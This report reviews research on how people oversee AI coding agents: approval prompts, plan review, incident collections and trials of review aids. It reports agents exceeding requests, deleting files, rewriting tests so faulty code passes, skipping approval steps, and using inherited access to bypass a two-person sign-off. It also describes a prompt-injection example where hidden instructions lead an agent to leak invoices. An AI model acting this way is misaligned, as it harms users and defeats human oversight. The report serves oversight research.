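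Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an agent that doesn't stop for approval probably does more in each turn, so the user has more to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions and those who leave after ten may also have been different kinds of users from the start.

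A user who overlooks an agent's misreading in the plan can still correct it by interrupting, if the agent's work makes it visible in time. They might well notice that a web page is coming out wrong, but they are less likely to stop a deletion that takes a second.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the damage done under manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 for severity.

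Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is unreliable because both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If people used the two modes equally often and each mode produced 60 seriously harmful sessions, the modes would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

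Users also choose which mode to work in. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake can do serious damage, regardless of how well people review it.

Even a fair comparison would show little about how carefully people read, because so many allow rules were in use that some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have triggered an approval prompt. The grading model also inferred what users wanted from what they typed, so it could have missed harm caused by misreading a vague request.

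### How developers work on plans

Interviews can help explain what is unclear from the usage records. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 developers had at least seven years of programming experience.

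Several developers treated a plan as a draft to work on with the agent, which would make rejecting a plan routine. One asked the agent to explain its choices, such as why it wanted two classes or had laid out the folders in a certain way. Another wrote the crucial piece of code by hand when the agent kept missing the point in its plan. They put in this effort early because they expected it to save them from reviewing and repairing code later. Developers also split large tasks into small ones, which left the agent fewer decisions to make on its own.

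One developer described a misreading that an overly general plan can cause. Someone says they are travelling from X to Y and will stop at T for a break. The agent adds T to the route, but the developer wanted a setting for the length of the stop. A plan to "add a stop at T" would fit both readings.

Few developers watched the agent while it worked. Most waited until it had finished, and then relied on four shortcuts:

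- They assumed that the agent had done what its plan described.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

Relying on the plan matters most when the agent has misread the user's intent. One developer said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between. If the plan already contains a misreading, work that follows it faithfully will look correct. The user then loses a later chance to notice the mistake and has to catch it when approving the plan.

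The other habits have similar weaknesses. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This is a reasonable check for careless errors, but both agents can easily misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

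Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users at well-funded companies, who gave their agents fairly small tasks. Other users may put less work into plans. The researchers also relied on what developers told them, and someone who says they read every line may not do so when busy.

### What people say they read before approving

*Let the Agent Do It?* covers permission prompts in more detail. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a survey based on the interviews. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions, for which they could choose more than one answer.

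| What people said they do with permission prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the prompt names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Most people (76.6%) said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is consistent with sensible delegation, in which people save their attention for higher stakes.

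Some interviewees sensibly read less when the agent worked in a sandbox, where it could do little damage. Others read less because they had seen too many similar requests, and 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read none of the code and only tested that it worked before shipping it.

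The survey probably overstates how careful people are. Of the respondents, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. They were also volunteers, and many may have taken part because they already cared about permissions. Anthropic's paid testers had much less reason to care, and they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People's ordinary behaviour may therefore lie somewhere between that of the two groups.

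Most of the cues people described are signs of danger. Deleting a folder looks alarming whatever the user asked for, but an agent that has misread the user's request may propose an ordinary edit to an expected file. The most useful cue for catching misread intent is whether an action fits the task, and 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to allow one that didn't. But they can use this cue only if the approval prompt shows the mismatch. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent then did something they hadn't expected.

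### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports about agents misusing access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The reports cover 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm.

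The researchers named wrong actions by the model as a cause in 130 reports. In 76 of these, the agent pursued the wrong goal, such as by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. In 50, it went beyond the request. The wrong goals also include rewriting tests so that faulty code would pass, so not all of these cases were misreadings of the request.

Zhong and colleagues list user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, so there was no review. In 31, the prompt told the user too little to make an informed decision. Six reports fell into both groups, so an uninformative prompt was the only problem with the review in 25. The paper has no separate category for people who approved a clear prompt without reading it.

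Even a careful reader could not have told from some of those prompts what would run. When several commands were joined together, one version of Codex showed only the first. An agent might also ask to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

Even a simple task can produce a permission request that is hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file, it requested permission to run a dense line of shell code. They could also tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. A user who chose that option to get past one small edit would give up the chance to review later edits made with `sed -i`.

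In 83% of the harm reports that recorded when users noticed the damage, they noticed it at once. This can't be the rate for agents' mistakes in general, because people don't report damage they haven't discovered. A missing folder is also much easier to notice than a report that covers the wrong quarter.

### A wider collection of incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure in interactions between people and agents. Its definition of agents is broad enough to include voice assistants and companion chatbots, and in 453 of the incidents the system did little without a person's involvement.

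In the most common type of incident, with 261 cases, an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

In one incident, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to clean up a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Wang and colleagues cite this as a case in which the agent misread an ordinary request and the user could have caught the error if given the chance. The user probably would have noticed the folder if the agent had named it in a short list of things to delete, since few people would overlook their own family photographs there, but might have missed it in a list of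 400 files.

Adding an approval step doesn't guarantee that a person gets the chance to review what an agent is about to do. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can skip the step, or that the step may not cover the one operation that matters. An agent can also gain a person's authority to approve changes. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours.

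Wang and colleagues also warn that approval can become a rubber stamp, but they cite earlier research on automation rather than any of their 695 incidents. The databases they used don't record whether an approval step existed or whether anyone read what it showed. Their categories don't separate users who approved a plan in advance from those who saw only a summary afterwards. The collection can therefore show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often plan approval prevents it.

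It also leaves out many incidents that were in the databases. When the researchers checked 280 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests they missed roughly 230. All 23 fit the existing types of failure, so the omissions matter more for the counts than for the list of types.

### Permission for a whole workspace

Few published cases record both what a person approved and what they wanted. In one, reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interviewee asked an agent to change one project and gave it access to their entire workspace, which contained several. The agent changed other projects too.

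The interviewee had approved where the agent could work, but the mistake was about what the task included. They may have thought the request had already settled this by naming one project. Their account fits two explanations of the mistake. The agent may have misread the request by treating its wider access as part of the instruction, or it may have understood the limit and overreached because it decided that the other projects needed matching changes.

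Thinking harder about whether to grant access to the workspace might not have helped, because granting it can be sensible. Projects often share code, and an agent may need to read one project to change another. The researchers conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

A plan could have exposed the problem, depending on its wording. Suppose the user wanted a new date format in the billing project. "I'll update the date format wherever it appears" could mean throughout billing or across every project. "I'll update the date format in billing, payroll and reports" includes two projects that the user never mentioned. Separate prompts for each file would also have revealed the extra changes, if the user was still reading the prompts when the agent reached payroll.

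Some users stop reading approval prompts. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent repeatedly deleted configuration files with `rm -rf`, a command that removes files without asking for confirmation, and the user approved each deletion without reading the prompt. Naming the target more clearly would not have helped this user, but it might have been enough for the user in the workspace case.

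The same collection includes a rare example of a review that worked. A user asked GitHub's Copilot agent to move a file, and the agent proposed deleting the entire folder instead, but the permission prompt prevented the deletion. People who stop a mistake this way lose nothing and have little reason to report it, so incident reports can't be used to estimate how often people catch mistakes.

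## Trials of ways to improve review

Trials can show what helps people catch more mistakes, because researchers change how a review works and count the mistakes reviewers miss. But few of these trials tested whether reviewers catch misreadings of what a person wanted; most used wrong answers, faulty code or forbidden actions.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who sees an AI's answer first may only ask whether it looks acceptable. Cognitive forcing is a term from medicine for steps that interrupt quick judgments, such as a checklist or an enforced pause. One version makes people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

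Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested answers, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The simpler designs showed its suggestion at once, with an explanation. The forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

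| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing hardly changed the scores across all meals, which implies that people gave fewer right answers with it when the AI was right. On those meals, people apparently found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% with forcing.

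The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting. People who did well when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less.

A newer trial with doctors found no benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before listening. The other half gave their own verdict first and could then revise it.

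Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first did not improve it overall. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right and the other group got 65%, although with 24 people in each group, that gap alone could be due to chance. The initial verdicts of the group that judged first stayed about as accurate throughout, so in the last block its members were replacing right answers with the AI's wrong ones.

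Their confidence in those initial verdicts fell anyway. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the pictures on the screen. But the result fits a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

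Users have less reason to doubt themselves about what they wanted. Before opening a plan, they could write down what should change and what should stay the same. This might help them catch a plan that contradicts their note, but a user who wrote "my old branches are gone" would find no contradiction in a plan that restated this in polished wording.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which can look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note cause the agent to put every individual invoice in a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to email the file to the auditor. The user has already approved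 the auditor as a recipient, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains individual invoices.

The researchers designed a screen that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The reviewer has to decide whether sending it would break the restriction. The software works out the effect of the action from its own record of what the agent read and wrote, never from the agent's description.

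In the trial, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
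| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

From the first screen to the last, the detection rate rose by 31 percentage points and the false alarm rate by only 6, so a general increase in caution doesn't explain the improvement.

Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, and there is only weak evidence that arranging them by consequence reduced unsafe approvals. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points lower with that arrangement, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

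The first two screens also left out the user's restriction, which the volunteers needed to see because they were judging someone else's request. Real users would usually remember their own restrictions, so they might gain less from the fuller screens.

Catching each additional unsafe request takes more review time when such requests are rare. Suppose 2% of requests are unsafe and the rates from the trial still hold. Using the consequence screen instead of the short description would add about 28 minutes per 100 requests and catch 0.6 more unsafe ones. Each extra catch would therefore take about 46 minutes and come with about nine extra rejections of legitimate requests. That would be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a company's database, but not to prevent a badly named file.

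If a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, this kind of screen would show that request next to a sentence such as "This removes 14 branches from the shared server, including nine that colleagues created." The software could get "the shared server" from the Git command, so the phrase would appear even if the agent hadn't noticed that the request was ambiguous. Asking the agent to state its assumptions can't guarantee that the user would see this detail. But the command may not exist yet when the user approves the plan, so the screen would have to appear just before the deletion.

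The sentence stating the consequence also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately, without human reviewers, and it flagged 107 of 120 violations. They have not yet tested whether people notice when the stated consequence is wrong.

### Examples and tests instead of prose

An agent can also ask the user about one concrete case. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that does this for programmers. When a user asks for a function, TiCoder drafts several versions and looks for an input on which they give different results. It asks the user whether a particular result is right for that input, then discards the drafts that don't fit the answer.

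*Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates this with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The request doesn't specify whether the result can contain duplicates. A user who rejects an example with a duplicate answers that question, perhaps without having thought of it before.

TiCoder prefers tests that split the drafts evenly. If $G^+$ is the set of drafts that pass a test and $G^-$ is the set that fail it, the test's score is

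$$\frac{\min(|G^+|,|G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|,|G^-|)}.$$

With five drafts, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3. A test that all five pass scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish between them. This method can expose an ambiguity that the model wouldn't have mentioned, but if every draft misreads the request in the same way, no test will separate them.

Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers do three short tasks, each with a different assistant. Each task was to find the one correct program among up to five.

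| | Chose correctly | Average time | Mental workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approved or rejected two test results | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the results for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was significant, but the differences in time were not. Each percentage is based on at most 15 judgments. Some of the gain came from the tool removing one or two wrong programs from the list, which makes the choice easier even for someone who reads no more carefully.

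People can also get the tests wrong. One test asked for the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had suggested it. But in another task, everyone rejected the two wrong results that the tool proposed.

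Those programmers worked from a description the researchers gave them. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing misread intent by leaving the design to the participants. They asked 14 programmers to add features to software that manages conference papers, such as rules about who can see what. Each programmer did one task with Claude Code, which wrote plans, and another with Aporia, a tool that asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and turns each answer into tests. Both tools ran on the same model.

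Afterwards, participants described the rules they thought they had built, without looking at the code. The code contradicted 12.1% of these rules after they used Claude Code and 4.7% after they used Aporia (about 1.3 and 0.5 rules per person). One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the papers' PDF files. Another began to doubt the plan only when answering the survey, and said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

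Some of the contradictions may have been coding errors rather than misreadings, but either way people didn't get what they wanted. The questions may have helped more than the tests. Participants made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia, and nine of them said it raised points they hadn't considered. They rated the tests 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the running list of their decisions.

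For the branch request, a useful example would be a branch that only one of the two readings would delete:

> The branch "spring-report" exists only on the shared server. A colleague last changed it in April. Should I delete it?

A user who meant local copies would probably say no and realise what the agent was about to do. If the example were a branch that exists in both places, the user might say yes while thinking only of the local copy. An agent could find a better example by drafting several deletion commands and looking for a branch that only some of them would delete.

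### Questions about ambiguous requests

An agent that detects an ambiguous request can ask what the user meant, and good questions can save time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared two assistants that asked people questions to match a reference description and image. People answered an average of 2.8 questions from an assistant trained to ask better ones and 4.9 from the untrained version. Rounds with the trained assistant took 440 seconds instead of 534, and the results were slightly closer to the reference.

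An assistant's questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Each task had three stated requirements. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before making recommendations, and asked the others nothing. Each person saw three sets of recommendations, two of which broke a requirement.

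In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. It would then recommend one that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive, although the task required installation within one week.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading before evaluating | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
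| Accepted flawed answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Identified the planted error in writing | 38% | 30% |

The last difference was not significant. After questions, people also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but they didn't trust the assistant more in general.

People accepted 60% of flawed answers when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked them about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. They may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it. The answers also fitted their stated preferences better on those topics, which might have made them look right. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

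Noticing an error didn't always lead people to object. In 24% of the cases where people later said they had noticed a specific error, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged.

The questions did have a benefit, since people asked for changes based on personal preference in 11% of cases instead of 19%. But the assistant always followed their answers, so the trial shows how a question can affect the rest of the review when the answer is followed, not how often questions reveal a misreading.

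If the agent asks, "Should I delete the branches from your computer or from the shared server?", the user can correct the misreading in a few words. But if it asks only how old a branch must be to be deleted, the user may feel they have already dealt with the deletion. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that they would then be less likely to notice a problem with where the branches are.

### Passing routine requests to an automatic check

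Another approach is to show people fewer approval requests. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the current project without asking. A second model checks most other actions, including shell commands. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user.

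The check reads what the user wrote and what the agent proposes to do, but not the agent's explanation. An agent that has misunderstood a request can write a persuasive case for the wrong action, for example by arguing that the user implicitly approved it, and a check that reads this argument may make the same mistake. The software also hides from the check the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could plant instructions there. As a result, the check sometimes lacks useful facts. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

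Anthropic also tried showing the check the agent's messages and the results of its actions, but this made the check worse at handling actions that went beyond the request. When shown only the actions, the check had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

People who approve plans are in almost the opposite position, because a plan is the agent's explanation. The consequence screen in Hossain and colleagues' trial is closer to Anthropic's design, since it shows the user's own words next to the recorded action.

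The 17% miss rate given earlier comes from 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, so the check missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overreach nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The check misread this vague request, as an agent might, as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the history on the server.

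The check should do better with the branch request, because its instructions say that a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise a batch deletion. But it would never examine the change that made the web page of memes scrollable, since edits inside the project go ahead without it. So it can catch some misreadings that lead to dangerous actions, but not those that lead to ordinary edits.

### Planting errors on purpose

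Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports use software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive to the image of a real bag. The software then tells the screener whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise lack. The software also measures their detection rate. At many airports, screeners whose rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can go back to work.

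According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airports have used these images mainly for training and monitoring. In the paper's experiments, scattering planted targets among ordinary images also helped people detect rare targets. The experiments then tested whether this benefit extends to targets that look different from the planted ones. The same question would matter for plans, because a user who practises on wrong dates might get better at checking dates without getting better at noticing that "local" is missing.

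Planted items also have to be convincing. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that some projected threat images look artificial, which could undermine the method.

In an agent's plan, the software could change a detail the user had specified, such as replacing 2023 with 2024. It would reveal the change after the user responded, and never carry out the altered plan. It couldn't reliably insert a wrong assumption about something the user hadn't specified, because the request wouldn't show what the user meant.

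If a user approves three plans a day and the software plants an error in one of every 20, the user will receive about three planted errors a month. If 2% of plans are already flawed, this would raise the share of flawed plans to about 7%. Three errors are too few to measure one person's detection rate, but a company with 300 users would collect about 900 results a month, enough to estimate the average detection rate to within a few percentage points. Reading the altered plans carefully, at five minutes each, would take each user about 15 minutes a month, though some users might find this more annoying than the time suggests.

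The evidence that planting errors helps reviewers comes from work with images, and none of the trials in this section tested it on plans. Feedback may help with text too, since programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent defects after learning how they had done.

### Better detection or just faster review

Leaving aside the automatic check, which takes the reviewer's place, only some of these remedies have helped people catch more errors.

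| Remedy | Errors caught | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or rejecting test results | More | Lower workload |
| Yes-or-no design questions with tests | Fewer mismatches left in the code | No clear change in workload |
| Consequence screen instead of a short description | More | Slower, with more false alarms |
| Consequence screen instead of a full log | Possibly more | Faster |
| Deciding first or waiting | More with meals | Less liked |
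| Deciding first | No overall gain with heartbeats | Confidence fell as the AI got worse |
| Planted targets with feedback | More in visual searches | More false alarms when they came in bursts |
| Questions about preferences | No gain, possibly fewer | Faster and more satisfied |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display of requirements and assumptions. It also made reviews faster, but people caught no more errors and were more confident when they missed one.

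Faster review can still be useful if people catch as many errors, because careful reading that takes half as much extra time is worth doing at half the risk. Extra confidence is useful only if it helps people tell good answers from bad ones. In Zheng and colleagues' trial, asking questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of flawed answers by 13.
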